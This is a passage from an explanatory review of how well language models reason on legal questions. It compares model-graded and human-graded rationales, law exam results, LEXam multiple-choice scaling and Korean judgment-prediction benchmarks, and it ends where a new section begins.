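Assuming independence probably makes this estimate too high. Mishra and colleagues also compared the grader's judgments of whole rationales with people's. Of the 36 right answers whose reasoning people considered faultless, the grader flagged eight, or 22%. For GPT-4-turbo, it flagged four of 16.

These rates allow a rough correction. Let *a* be the share of faultless rationales that the grader flags, and suppose for simplicity that it catches every real flaw. The true flawed share is then

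$$F = \frac{F_{\text{measured}} - a}{1 - a}$$

GPT-4-turbo's measured share is 42.5%. With *a* at 25%, the corrected share is about 23%. With *a* at 41%, which the independence assumption gives for five premises, it is about 3%. Both estimates are imprecise. Four false alarms in 16 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 10% to about 50%, so the corrected share could be between zero and about 36%. The grader also misses some real errors, and allowing for those would raise the result by a few points.

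Nobody graded GPT-4o's rationales by hand, so the grader's false-alarm rate on them is unknown. If it were 25%, as it was for GPT-4-turbo, the flawed share of GPT-4o's rationales would fall from 40% to about 19%. But the rate could be higher, because GPT-4o wrote more premises and so gave the grader more chances to raise a false alarm, or lower, because a model may be lenient when it grades its own reasoning.

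The results also depend heavily on which model does the grading. When Mishra and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash and kept the same prompts, the new grader passed only about 21% of the sound premises in Mistral-7B's rationales. It would have marked almost every rationale as flawed, whichever model wrote it. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of riddles, a GPT-4o grader built for a similar purpose matched human labels about 71% of the time.

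### The rationales that people graded

Before the grader was built, four students graded four models' answers to the same 30 questions. Their grades provide a measure of how often the reasoning was flawed that doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgment.

| Model | Right answers (people, 30 questions) | Of those, flawed | Flawed share, people | Flawed share, grader (175 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
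| Mistral-7B | 8 | 4 | 50% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13 | 5 | 38% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10 | 3 | 30% | 48% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 18 | 3 | 17% | 42% |

For every model, people found flaws in a smaller share of right answers than the grader did. Across the four models, people found flaws in 15 of 49 right answers (31%), while the grader found flaws in 54%.

The numbers for each model are tiny, though. Three flawed answers out of 18 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to about 40%. Even the count of three is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists only one flawed answer among 17 right ones, which would be 6%. (That table accounts for 29 of GPT-4-turbo's 30 answers.)

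The 30 questions may also be harder than average, since GPT-4-turbo got 60% of them right, compared with 72.5% of the full set. False alarms can't easily explain the gap for Llama-3-8B, because the grader passed all nine of the model's faultless rationales. That gap may come from the choice of questions, chance, or errors that the students missed.

The students had the book's explanations and agreed well with one another. When three of them separately graded the same ten rationales, their average Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All ten rationales came from Mistral-7B, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than GPT-4-turbo's.

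GPT-4-turbo's share therefore seems more likely to be around 20% than 42%. The hand count (17%) and the corrected figure (23%) both support this, but they aren't independent, because the false-alarm rate used for the correction comes from the same 30 questions as the hand count.

### Three answers about Marla's domicile

The question about Marla, who moved from Montana to Denver for a course, shows how different the flagged errors can be. The answer depends on whether she intends to stay indefinitely, which according to the passage means having no plan to leave at a definite time or when a definite event happens. In the passage's example, an actor named Acari leaves Hawaii for a one-year job in California and plans to go to New York afterwards. He remains domiciled in Hawaii because his stay in California has an end date and he doesn't live in New York yet.

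Marla has a six-month lease and isn't sure she wants to be a hair stylist. If she likes the course, she will finish it and look for work in Denver or elsewhere in the West, possibly Montana. If she doesn't, she will drop out and look for work, hopefully in Denver. The course has an end date, but she has no plan to leave Colorado on that date, so she is domiciled in Colorado.

One model answered Montana, reasoning that a six-month lease shows Marla has no open-ended intention to stay. This reasoning is wrong because people often rent for six months in a place where they expect to remain, and it led the model to the wrong answer.

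Mistral-7B answered Colorado, but it wrote that Marla's intention to stay for the duration of her course could establish her domicile there. The grader correctly flagged this as a misinterpretation. Staying only until a course ends is like Acari's year in California. If Marla had planned to return to Montana after graduating, the same reasoning would still have led to Colorado, which would then have been the wrong answer.

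The answer that called Marla's intent "somewhat ambiguous" also chose Colorado, but the grader flagged it for treating her open-ended plans as ambiguous. Marla's plans can be uncertain in their details and still clearly meet the test. A model that thought she might not meet it would be making a legal mistake.

But nothing else in the rationale suggests that mistake, so the word "ambiguous" is at most imprecise. The flagged premise then describes her plans more or less accurately, and the conclusion relies on her having no definite plans to leave, which is the relevant question under the test. The model could have written "open-ended" instead without changing the rest of the argument.

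Both Colorado answers received the same label, a right conclusion from false premises, and both score zero on correctness. Only Mistral's misapplied the rule.

### Why right answers come with flagged errors

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the models often reach right answers through superficial patterns learned in training rather than genuine reasoning. This is plausible, since the questions come from the textbook's fourth edition, published in 2019, and may have been in the training data. GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B also sometimes chose the right letter but altered the text of the option, which the researchers take as a possible sign that the models were trained on similar material.

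The paper doesn't test this explanation. One could test it by changing the facts of a question so that a different option became right. A model that relied on familiar patterns would tend to give the same answer as before.

Lucky guesses can't account for most of the right answers GPT-4o gave with a flagged error in the rationale. The questions shown in the paper have four or five options, so a random guess would be right 20% to 25% of the time. GPT-4o chose the right option in about 53% of all the answers whose rationales failed on correctness. It could have relied on a memorized pattern or on sound reasoning in the rest of the rationale.

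Some errors are harmless, like calling Pollux a company. In the question about the extra cent, Mistral-7B's answer included the correct statement that the Constitution sets no minimum amount for diversity cases. The annotator marked this as an error because it was irrelevant to a question about the statutory minimum.

In other cases, the model may make a real error that its final answer doesn't depend on. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced how steps in a model's reasoning depend on one another. They marked errors in the reasoning of three models, all trained to reason at length before answering, on mathematics and science problems. Of the erroneous steps, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

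Those percentages probably don't apply to the civil procedure questions, because long reasoning traces contain many abandoned attempts, while a rationale of four or five premises has little room for them. But the study shows that an error in the text is weak evidence that the answer depended on it. GPT-3.5's answer about Sophia and Ava in LegalBench likewise didn't have to depend on its mistake, since the amount of the claim was enough to decide the case.

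The remaining explanation is that the grader was wrong. The comparison with people suggests that grader errors account for a large part of GPT-4-turbo's 42%, perhaps more than half. Dividing the rest between memorized patterns and harmless errors would require removing the faulty premise from each flagged right answer and checking whether a valid argument remained.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by putting their error definitions in the prompt. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by up to four points, while Gemini-1.5-Flash's improved with two prompting methods and got slightly worse with two others. The researchers report only accuracy for this experiment, so it isn't clear whether the reasoning behind the right answers improved.

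### Step-level checks of newer models

At least one later paper, *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports a comparable rate. It presents a way to train small models for legal work and also tests larger models on four yes-or-no tasks from LegalBench. The larger models include GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2025. The paper reports verdict accuracy and the share of rationales in which another model found no error.

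Each cell gives verdict accuracy, then the share of error-free rationales, both in percent. The flawed share implied by these two numbers is in brackets.

| Task | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer contracts | 98 / 81 (17%) | 98 / 92 (6%) |
| Other contracts | 92 / 92 (0%) | 96 / 93 (3%) |
| Privacy policies | 67 / 60 (10%) | 83 / 65 (22%) |
| Applying tax statutes | 83 / 62 (25%) | 86 / 51 (41%) |

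If the model grader assessed every rationale correctly, the shares in brackets are minimums, because some of the error-free rationales may belong to wrong verdicts. In that case, fewer right verdicts have error-free rationales than the calculation assumes.

But the grader was Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Qwen3-30B, and it failed a rationale for any potential error. It may have wrongly failed many sound rationales, especially on the tax questions, which are harder to check. The 41% therefore has the same weakness as the 40% for GPT-4o on civil procedure, and neither figure confirms the other. The difference between tasks is more informative. Both models had the highest share of flawed rationales on the tax questions, where they had to apply a statute to facts, and lower shares on questions about what a document says.

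Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, used step-level checks to correct a model's reasoning as it predicted the decisions of Hong Kong courts. With legal experts, they defined eight types of error:

- misapplying a legal principle
- drawing conclusions that the facts don't support
- leaving a key dispute unaddressed
- misjudging whether the evidence holds together
- getting the scope of compensation wrong
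- dividing liability wrongly among several parties
- imposing a sentence out of line with the usual standards
- reaching a judgment that nobody could enforce

This list is more specific than the civil procedure study's single category of misinterpretation, and each type has its own remedy. In one case, a woman sued the operator of Hong Kong's metro after slipping in a station. The model first applied strict liability, which would make the operator liable even if it had been careful. The system then looked up the law, found that the operator only had to take reasonable care, and dismissed the claim.

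A separate model decides which steps need correcting. It scores each step on whether it fits the facts and the law, whether it advances the argument, and how often reasoning that continues from it reaches the court's actual decision. The lowest of the three scores counts, so a step that misapplies a rule can't pass just because it happens to lead to the right verdict. On 160 hand-labeled steps, this model was right 85.7% of the time.

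Correction raised the accuracy of the predicted decisions from 74.5% to 80.3%. When Shi and colleagues turned off only the remedy for misapplied principles, accuracy fell to 77.2%, the largest drop for any of the eight remedies. Misapplied rules were therefore changing a fair number of verdicts. The experiment doesn't show how many right verdicts were reached by misapplying rules, because correcting the reasoning in those cases would leave accuracy unchanged.

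Other recent evaluations grade reasoning without reporting what share of it is flawed. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scores the steps of Chinese legal answers for order, completeness, correctness and repetition. A step counts as correct if it plays an appropriate role in the argument, which is not the same as getting the law right. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on environmental law enforcement in China. Its model grader assesses conclusions and reasoning together, so the combined score can't show how often a right conclusion was based on bad reasoning.

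*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) also uses a combined mark, from 0 to 10, for answers based on Thai court decisions. The best of 33 current models scored 7.78. One of the paper's experiments resembles Ana's case, in which a model used the wrong threshold. In it, 13 open-weight models received either the law in force when the court decided a case or the current version, which includes Parliament's later amendments. On the 428 questions where the amendment had changed the rule, the models lost an average of only 0.45 points when they read the wrong version. Many amendments presumably don't affect the point that decides a particular case, so a model can apply the wrong version and still answer correctly.

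Newer models may also reason better, in which case the earlier rates of flawed reasoning would be too high for them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared models on logic problems, where a program can check whether each step follows. On an easy set, models trained to reason at length and ordinary models got similar numbers of answers right, but the reasoning models' steps were more often valid. DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models, produced fully correct reasoning more than 96% of the time. On a harder set, even the reasoning models sometimes left out steps or drew invalid inferences.

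## Law exams: essay marks compared with multiple-choice scores

Law exams are another place to look for right answers with bad reasoning. Professors who mark essays read the whole analysis, and a student who merely guesses the outcome earns very little.

American professors mostly give recent reasoning models A grades on law exams. But a grade combines the verdict and the analysis in one mark, so it can't show how many right verdicts rest on flawed reasoning. The best evidence law exams offer on that question comes from multiple-choice tests. In one experiment, researchers made it impossible for a model to misjudge part of a question and still find the right option by elimination, and the best model's accuracy fell by almost half.

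### How examiners mark a law essay

A typical essay question describes a dispute and asks how the law applies to it. American students usually answer in the IRAC order (issue, rule, application, conclusion). German students write an opinion that states each question, defines the legal requirements, applies them to the facts and reaches a result. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade such answers, describes schemes that split the expected answer into parts, each with its own points. Students can earn points for finding an issue, stating the rule and applying it to the facts, and the conclusion is only one of the parts.

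The Thai Bar Council publishes a scale that shows how little a bare conclusion can be worth. Examiners give each answer 0 to 10 points, and the range open to them depends on whether the final answer is right and how good the reasoning is. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, set out its eight tiers roughly like this:

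| Reasoning | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | lowest tier |
| Some | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | no tier |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | no tier |

A right answer with unusable reasoning gets at most one point, which is less than the 2 to 4 points given to a wrong answer with good reasoning. A right answer with good reasoning gets 7 or 8.

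German examination law adds two rules that benchmarks rarely follow. According to Nagl, an examiner must not mark a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons, although the candidate can still lose points for a weak argument. An examiner also must not penalize the same error twice. Suppose a student misreads Ana's $60,000 claim as $90,000 and then reasons correctly from that figure that the court has jurisdiction. The student loses points once for the misreading but can still earn credit for the later steps, even though the verdict is wrong. In the civil procedure study, the same answer would score zero on correctness.

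Markers disagree a lot. In 1968, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Nagl gives the reliability of a single professor's grades as 0.58, where 1 would be perfect, and the reliability of the average of all 17 professors' grades as 0.96. In a more recent German study, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 practice exams. The markers had a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

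Some of this disagreement is about right verdicts with defective reasoning. One of the Thai questions turned on an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. Three candidates got the first part right but cited only the general rule. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. The official scale doesn't specify whether reasoning that omits the decisive provision is "unusable" or "good".

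The three examiners agreed well on the other two questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, but their alpha on the question with the exception was −0.34. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So experienced examiners with the same scale and model answer can agree about most essays and still disagree strongly about how serious it is to reach the right result without the right rule.

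### ChatGPT's exams at Minnesota

In an early study with blind marking, Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, had the original ChatGPT take four final exams at the University of Minnesota. One of the four professors generated the answers and formatted them like students' exams. The other three marked the essays without knowing which exam was ChatGPT's. (The tax exam had no essays, so it needed no blind marking.)

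| Course | Multiple choice | Essays | Grade | Rank in class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | 21 of 25 | yes | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | none | yes | B− | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | 24 of 60 | none | C− | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | 6 of 10 | yes | C− | 75th of 75 |

These grades average a C+, while the professors graded on a curve with an average of about B+. ChatGPT passed every course but finished at or near the bottom of each class.

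ChatGPT's average essay was at the 17th percentile of the students, slightly better than its average multiple-choice result, which was at the 7th. This comparison is a poor test of whether its reasoning was better than its verdicts. Percentiles depend on how well the students did, and the multiple-choice average includes a tax exam on which ChatGPT got only 8 of 29 mathematical questions right.

On the constitutional law exam, ChatGPT answered 84% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but on an essay question that required students to find the issues themselves, it clearly identified only one of five. Multiple-choice questions usually don't test this skill because they state the issue to be decided.

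The markers thought ChatGPT was good at stating rules. For example, it explained a notoriously difficult provision of federal benefits law, quoted the statute and cited the relevant Supreme Court cases. It generally didn't invent facts, perhaps because the prompts told it not to fabricate cases.

Applying the rules was one of the model's biggest problems, and many of its attempts were conclusory at best. In Torts, it correctly wrote that liability would depend on whether the defendant's actions caused the injury, but didn't assess whether they had. In Constitutional Law, it found an issue about the appointment of officials and cited some of the right cases, but didn't state the legal standard, identify the facts that raised the issue or use them to reach a conclusion.

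In a question about an employee's right to keep health coverage, ChatGPT also missed that the employer was too small for the rule to apply, which the professors considered a fairly easy point. In a longer question about remedies, it wrote about irrelevant claims and never discussed whether the remedy the person wanted was available.

Choi and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to reason before each multiple-choice answer. It got 44 of the 95 questions right, compared with 51 when it gave only a letter. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.138), but a shift like this makes the rough estimates of how often reasoning is flawed on LegalBench hard to trust.

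### Reasoning models on law exams in 2025 and 2026

Two years later, professors at the University of Maryland gave eight of their final exams to o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) lists three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. In the same experiment three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo had received grades from B+ to D.

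The B was in Administrative Law. For forty years, *Chevron* had required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in 2024, but that decision wasn't in o3's training data. One of the B+s was in Secured Transactions, where the professors had forgotten to give o3 an important part of the instructions.

A professor reading an Administrative Law essay will notice if a model applies *Chevron*, which has been overruled, but a multiple-choice answer key can miss the error. The model can often still get the outcome right, because a court that no longer has to defer to an agency may still agree with it. The Thai benchmark that gave models the wrong version of a statute showed something similar.

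In spring 2026, the Maryland professors repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. According to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), the model got two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. The professors suggest that performance may have plateaued. They think GPT-5.5 arguably did worse than o3, whose two lowest grades had explanations largely unrelated to its ability.

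This is weak evidence of a plateau. GPT-5.5 had one fewer A+ than o3, but its worst grade was better, and there were only eight exams each time. If a single professor's marks are as unreliable as they were in 1968, differences of this size mean very little. The exams were also graded on a curve, so once a model beats nearly all the students, better reasoning can't raise its grade much.

The 2025 marking wasn't fully blind. The professors planned a stricter test for the next round, in which the registrar would paste the model's answers into the normal exam software and the model would make occasional spelling mistakes, as hurried students do. It isn't clear whether they marked the 2026 exams this way.

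In early 2026, Akarajaradwong and colleagues had eight models and 42 law students answer the same three questions in a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners didn't know that any of the candidates were models. They had written the questions before collecting any answers, so no model could have seen them in training. The models averaged 13.12 points out of 30, below the usual pass mark of 15 but within the range of the students' scores.

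The Thai exam result shows that good grades at one American law school don't carry over to every exam. It doesn't show that blind marking explains the difference between an A and a fail, because the Thai exam covered a different legal system in a different language, and the eight models included open-weight ones as well as leading commercial models.

Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* describes a study in which 16 professors answered 40 contract law questions, then judged a mix of AI answers and other professors' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of the human answers as potentially misleading or harmful.

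These weren't exams, and an answer has to do much worse than contain an error to count as "misleading or harmful." But answers that applied the rules as thinly as those the Minnesota professors complained about in 2023 would probably have lost most of those comparisons. The models' written analysis has clearly improved since then, though neither the grades nor the preferences measure how many errors remain.

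### LEXam's open questions

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger set of questions, collected from 340 exams in 116 courses at the University of Zurich. It has 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. Most are in German, and most are about Swiss law. Each open question comes with a model answer written by a professor.

Model graders mark the open questions by comparing each response with the professor's answer. They write an explanation and feedback, then give a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A response that correctly covers two of the four sub-points in the professor's answer should get about 0.5. Some of the professors' answers are only lists of keywords, with a plus for elements the student must affirm and a minus for those the student must deny. Where the professor wrote both signs, either view is acceptable if the student argues it soundly.

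One question involves a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. A clause in the contract sends disputes to "arbitration in Switzerland" or to the French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A, and the task is to decide whether the Swiss statute on private international law governs the clause's validity.

The professor's answer goes through the statute's conditions. The arbitration must have its seat in Switzerland, and it is doubtful whether naming the country without a city is enough. At least one party must also live outside Switzerland, and the Swiss Federal Tribunal considers only the parties to the proceedings, not everyone who signed the contract. A and B both live in Switzerland, so the statute doesn't apply.

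The model answered that the statute does apply. It relied on the wrong article, treated "Switzerland" as a sufficient seat and never considered where the parties live. In effect, it answered a different question, namely what law governs an arbitration clause once the statute applies. The model grader gave the answer 0.2. Fan and colleagues often found this kind of mistake, along with inaccurate paraphrases of statutes, citations of laws that don't exist and confident conclusions with little analysis behind them.

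GPT-5 had the highest average on the open questions, 70.2 out of 100. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 67.4, and Anthropic's Claude-3.7-Sonnet and Claude-4.5-Sonnet both averaged about 63. GPT-4o, which had the best reasoning in the civil procedure study, averaged 56.9.

Some of the other scores are surprisingly low. Gemini-3-Pro-preview scored 55.4, twelve points below its predecessor, and GPT-5-nano scored 27.3, well below the older GPT-4.1-nano (43.7). One possible reason is that Fan and colleagues limited reasoning models to 8,192 tokens per question, including their hidden reasoning. A model that reasons at length could have run out of tokens before it finished its answer. If so, these scores partly measure how few tokens a model uses to reason, and even GPT-5's score might be too low.

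### Five statements with 4, 8, 16 or 32 options

LEXam's multiple-choice questions are mostly built from statements that can each be true or false. A question gives some facts and two to five statements, and each option is a combination of those statements, such as "i, iii and v". Only one combination is right, and the wrong options are chosen at random from the others.

On the version with 16 options, GPT-5.2 (52.5%) and Claude-4.6-Sonnet (52.4%) score highest, compared with about 6% for guessing. On the version with four options, GPT-5 leads with 62.7%, and guessing would give 25%.

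Fan and colleagues also tested how much the number of options matters. They gave seven models 385 questions, each with five statements, in four versions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options. The facts and the statements stayed the same. Five statements have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so the 32-option version lists all of them.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is calculated from the 32-option score.

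| Model | 4 options | 8 | 16 | 32 | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 81 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 60.9 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 33.0 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 42.3 | 33.2 | 26.3 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5 | 44.1 | 36.9 | 24.9 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 36.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 74 |
| o3-mini | 50.0 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 16.0 | 69 |

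To see why the scores fall, suppose the right combination is "i, iii and v", but a model wrongly thinks v is false and arrives at "i and iii". With 32 options, that combination is on the list, so the model picks it and gets the question wrong. With four options, there is a 90% chance that it isn't on the list. The model then has to pick the option closest to its own answer, which will often be the right one.

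With 32 options, a model that works through the statements needs all five judgments to be right. If it judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the question right with probability *p*⁵. For Gemini-2.5-Pro this gives

$$p = 0.356^{1/5} \approx 0.81$$

So a score of 35.6% is compatible with judging about 81% of statements correctly. That is still well short of reliable, because tossing a coin for each statement would get about half of them right. The 81% is also probably a little high. Mistakes tend to cluster in hard questions, and if they do here, the same 35.6% implies a lower average per statement.

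The same assumption can predict the other scores. Suppose the model judges each statement with 81% accuracy, picks the option that conflicts with the fewest of its judgments, and guesses when options tie.

| Options | Predicted accuracy | Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 69% |
| 8 | 56% | 52% |
| 16 | 44% | 45% |
| 32 | 36% (by construction) | 36% |

The predictions are close, given that the measured scores have standard errors of about 2.4 points. Fan and colleagues link the falling scores to guessing and reliance on spurious signals. The calculation can't rule that out, but it accounts for most of Gemini's drop without either, apart from guesses between tied options. The model may have understood the law equally well in all four versions, with the shorter lists hiding more of its mistakes.

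This gives something close to a flawed share. Gemini-2.5-Pro picked the right answer to 68.6% of the questions when given four options, but it seems to have judged all five statements correctly for only about 35.6%. With these as *A* and *C*, the flawed share is (68.6 − 35.6) / 68.6, or 48%. For DeepSeek-V3 it is 73%. So for around half or more of their right four-option answers, the models would probably have misjudged at least one statement.

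That figure isn't comparable to the 40% for GPT-4o on civil procedure, because nobody read the models' rationales here. It could be too high as a measure of flawed reasoning, because a model that is sure statement i is true can logically pick the only option that includes i without considering the other statements. It could also be too low, because a model can judge a statement correctly for a bad reason. But unlike the civil procedure figure, it doesn't depend on a model grader that raises false alarms.

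Some questions ask which statements are incorrect instead of which are correct. All the models did significantly worse on these, reasoning models especially. This also suggests that the models don't always judge each statement on its merits, since a model that did would only have to reverse its answer. However, the two groups contain different questions, so those asking for incorrect statements may also be harder in other ways.

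The best evidence on the newest models is GPT-5.2's score of 52.5% with 16 options. Under the assumptions above, a model would get that score by judging about 85% of statements correctly, whether a question has four statements or five. This is a modest improvement on Gemini-2.5-Pro's 81%, and some of it could come from the different mix of questions.

There is little to compare these scores with. Fan and colleagues gave 30 of the four-option questions on Swiss law to a law student, who got 60% right, and a jurist with doctoral training, who got 80% right.

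### How Fan and colleagues checked the marking

The open-question scores depend on the accuracy of the model graders, so three legally trained members of the team independently marked 50 answers themselves. They used the same professors' answers, and each spent about ten hours marking.

The experts' marks had an average correlation of 0.70, so they largely agreed about which answers were better. Their quadratic weighted kappa was lower, at 0.49. Unlike correlation, kappa also falls when one marker is consistently stricter than another. On a scale from 0 to 10, two experts' marks for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average.

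The benchmark's official grader has GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B each mark the answer, then uses the lowest mark. This helps offset the leniency common in model graders. GPT-4o's marks, for example, were 1.19 points above the experts' average. If two graders miss a problem, the score still falls when the third marks the answer down for it.

The rule lowers GPT-5's official score to 70.2, whereas each of the three graders alone would have given it an average between 76 and 78. The choice of grader can also change the ranking. With GPT-4o as the only grader, Gemini-2.5-Pro would rank first with 82.2, ahead of GPT-5 with 78.1. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 56.7, while the other two graders gave them about 45.

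Fan and colleagues then tested whether the combined grader could replace a human marker. They left out one expert at a time, averaged the other two experts' marks for each answer, and checked whether the grader or the left-out expert was closer to that average. The grader was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert they left out. They describe the grader as a "statistically justified replacement" for the experts.

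This test is easier to do well on than it sounds, because the experts often disagreed. An imaginary grader that gave every answer 3 out of 10 was about as close to the other two experts as the missing expert was. It still didn't pass, because the test requires a grader to be closer by a statistically significant margin. The combined grader is much better, and individual model graders' marks also correlated well with the experts' average. So LEXam's scores are probably a fair guide to which models write better answers, but they are less reliable as a measure of how good a particular answer is.

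The model graders may also treat unusual answers unfairly. They are told to penalize anything that isn't in the professor's answer unless they are certain it is correct and relevant, while the human experts were told not to penalize extra material if it was legally sound. Nagl found no study testing model graders on defensible alternative solutions or follow-on errors, so it is hard to say how often they would mark good reasoning as bad.

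### Two grades in one mark

The main problem with using exam marks to study right answers with wrong reasoning is that the marks don't separate the answer from the reasoning. On the Thai scale, a mark of 3 can mean a right answer with some reasoning or a wrong answer with good reasoning.

An average score also doesn't show how errors are spread across answers. GPT-5 would score 70 on LEXam if every answer covered about 70% of the expected points, or if 70% of its answers were perfect and the rest worthless. Every correct verdict could have an incomplete or faulty rationale in the first case, but none would in the second. Letter grades don't show whether the reasoning is sound either, since an A+ on a curve means that an essay was better than most students' essays, which may contain many mistakes themselves.

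Comparing a model's essay marks with its multiple-choice scores doesn't show whether its reasoning is better than its conclusions. GPT-5 scored 70.2 on LEXam's open questions and 62.7% on its four-option questions, but only the open questions give partial credit, and the two sets contain different questions from a different mix of courses.

Examiners could supply the missing information with little extra work. Under the Thai scheme, they choose a tier before a score, and the tier records the verdict and the quality of the reasoning separately. Dividing the number of right answers in the tiers for poor reasoning by the total number of right answers would give something close to a flawed share. The result would still depend on the examiner, because answers that left out the good-faith exception would count as flawed for one of the three Thai examiners and as sound for the other two.

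## Predicting court judgments: right orders and the issues behind them

A published court judgment contains an order, which can serve as an answer key, and the court's reasons, which a grader can compare with a model's. Researchers who test how well models predict judgments have mostly used only the order. Two studies also scored the reasoning, and their results seem to conflict. In Korean civil and administrative cases, models that did better on the issues within a case also predicted the court's order correctly more often. In free-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights, the quality of GPT-5.4's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its prediction was right.

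The two studies seem to conflict mostly because they measured reasoning differently. In the Korean study, researchers counted how many of the court's conclusions a model reproduced, while in the European study they rated how thoroughly it worked through the legal test. Neither measure shows how often a model reaches the right verdict by misapplying a rule.

### Judgments as trees of issues

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) turned 24,406 Korean district court judgments into a dataset called LEGIT (Legal Issue Trees). They left out criminal cases and claims for damages because judges have some discretion over sentences and amounts, so more than one order could be right. They set aside 300 cases for testing and corrected those by hand.

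In one case, the beneficiaries of an accident insurance policy sued the insurer for payment after a death. The policy covered a death only if the event that caused it was sudden, fortuitous and external. Choking would count as external, but an existing medical condition would not. The court dismissed the claim.

LEGIT represents each case as a tree, with the claim and the court's order at the top. Below them are the issues that decide the claim, such as whether the policy covers the death, and below those are narrower issues, such as whether the event was external. Each issue consists of a party's argument and the court's conclusion on it. The median case has seven issues.

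A model receives the facts and the claim but not the tree. It has to find the issues itself, reason about them and predict the order.

### The 10-point score

Lee and colleagues give 5 points for the right order, up to 2 for covering the court's issues and up to 3 for deciding them as the court did. If there are *N* issues below the top of the tree, and a response mentions *c* of them and decides *r* of those correctly, then

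$$\text{score} = 5o + \frac{2c + 3r}{N}$$

where *o* is 1 if the order is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the insurance case has four issues: whether the policy covers the death, whether the event was sudden, whether it was fortuitous, and whether it was external. Suppose the court found the event sudden and fortuitous but not external.

| Response | Order | Issues covered | Issues right | Score |
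|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the court on all four issues and dismisses the claim | right | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Says only that the policy doesn't cover the death and dismisses the claim | right | 1 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Dismisses the claim without giving reasons | right | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Discusses all four but finds the event external, so the insurer must pay | wrong | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |

An answer that says only "dismissed" therefore scores higher than a full analysis with one mistake that changes the outcome. Lee and colleagues give the order half the points because predicting it is the purpose of the task. The Thai bar examiners use a scale with nearly the opposite priorities.

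### Missed issues and wrong conclusions

GPT-4.1 scored highest of the twelve models, at 5.71. All twelve are from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better. A model that predicted the same order every time and gave no reasons would score only 5 even if it were always right. Lee and colleagues don't report what such a model would actually score, so it is hard to say how impressive the models' accuracy on orders is.

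They divide the models' mistakes into two types. A decomposition error is a failure to find the narrower issues that a broader one depends on. In the insurance case, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a small model from LG AI Research, never listed the three conditions and analyzed irrelevant points instead. A deduction error is a wrong conclusion about an issue that the model did find. OpenAI's o3 made one when it wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the person had choked.

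Both types of error made models more likely to get the broader issue wrong, and deduction errors had a larger effect. The models also covered fewer of the issues deeper in the tree. But when they did cover a deep issue, they were more likely to decide it correctly than one near the top.

The issue scores correlate strongly with whether the order is right. Lee and colleagues suggest that better reasoning causes more accurate orders. That is plausible, but some of the correlation reflects how hard the cases are, since models did worse on orders, coverage and conclusions when a case had more issues.

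The correlation is also partly built into the score. If a model decides that the policy covers the death, it will almost certainly order the insurer to pay, so its conclusion on the broadest issue and its order will usually be right or wrong together.

### How well lawyers and model graders agreed

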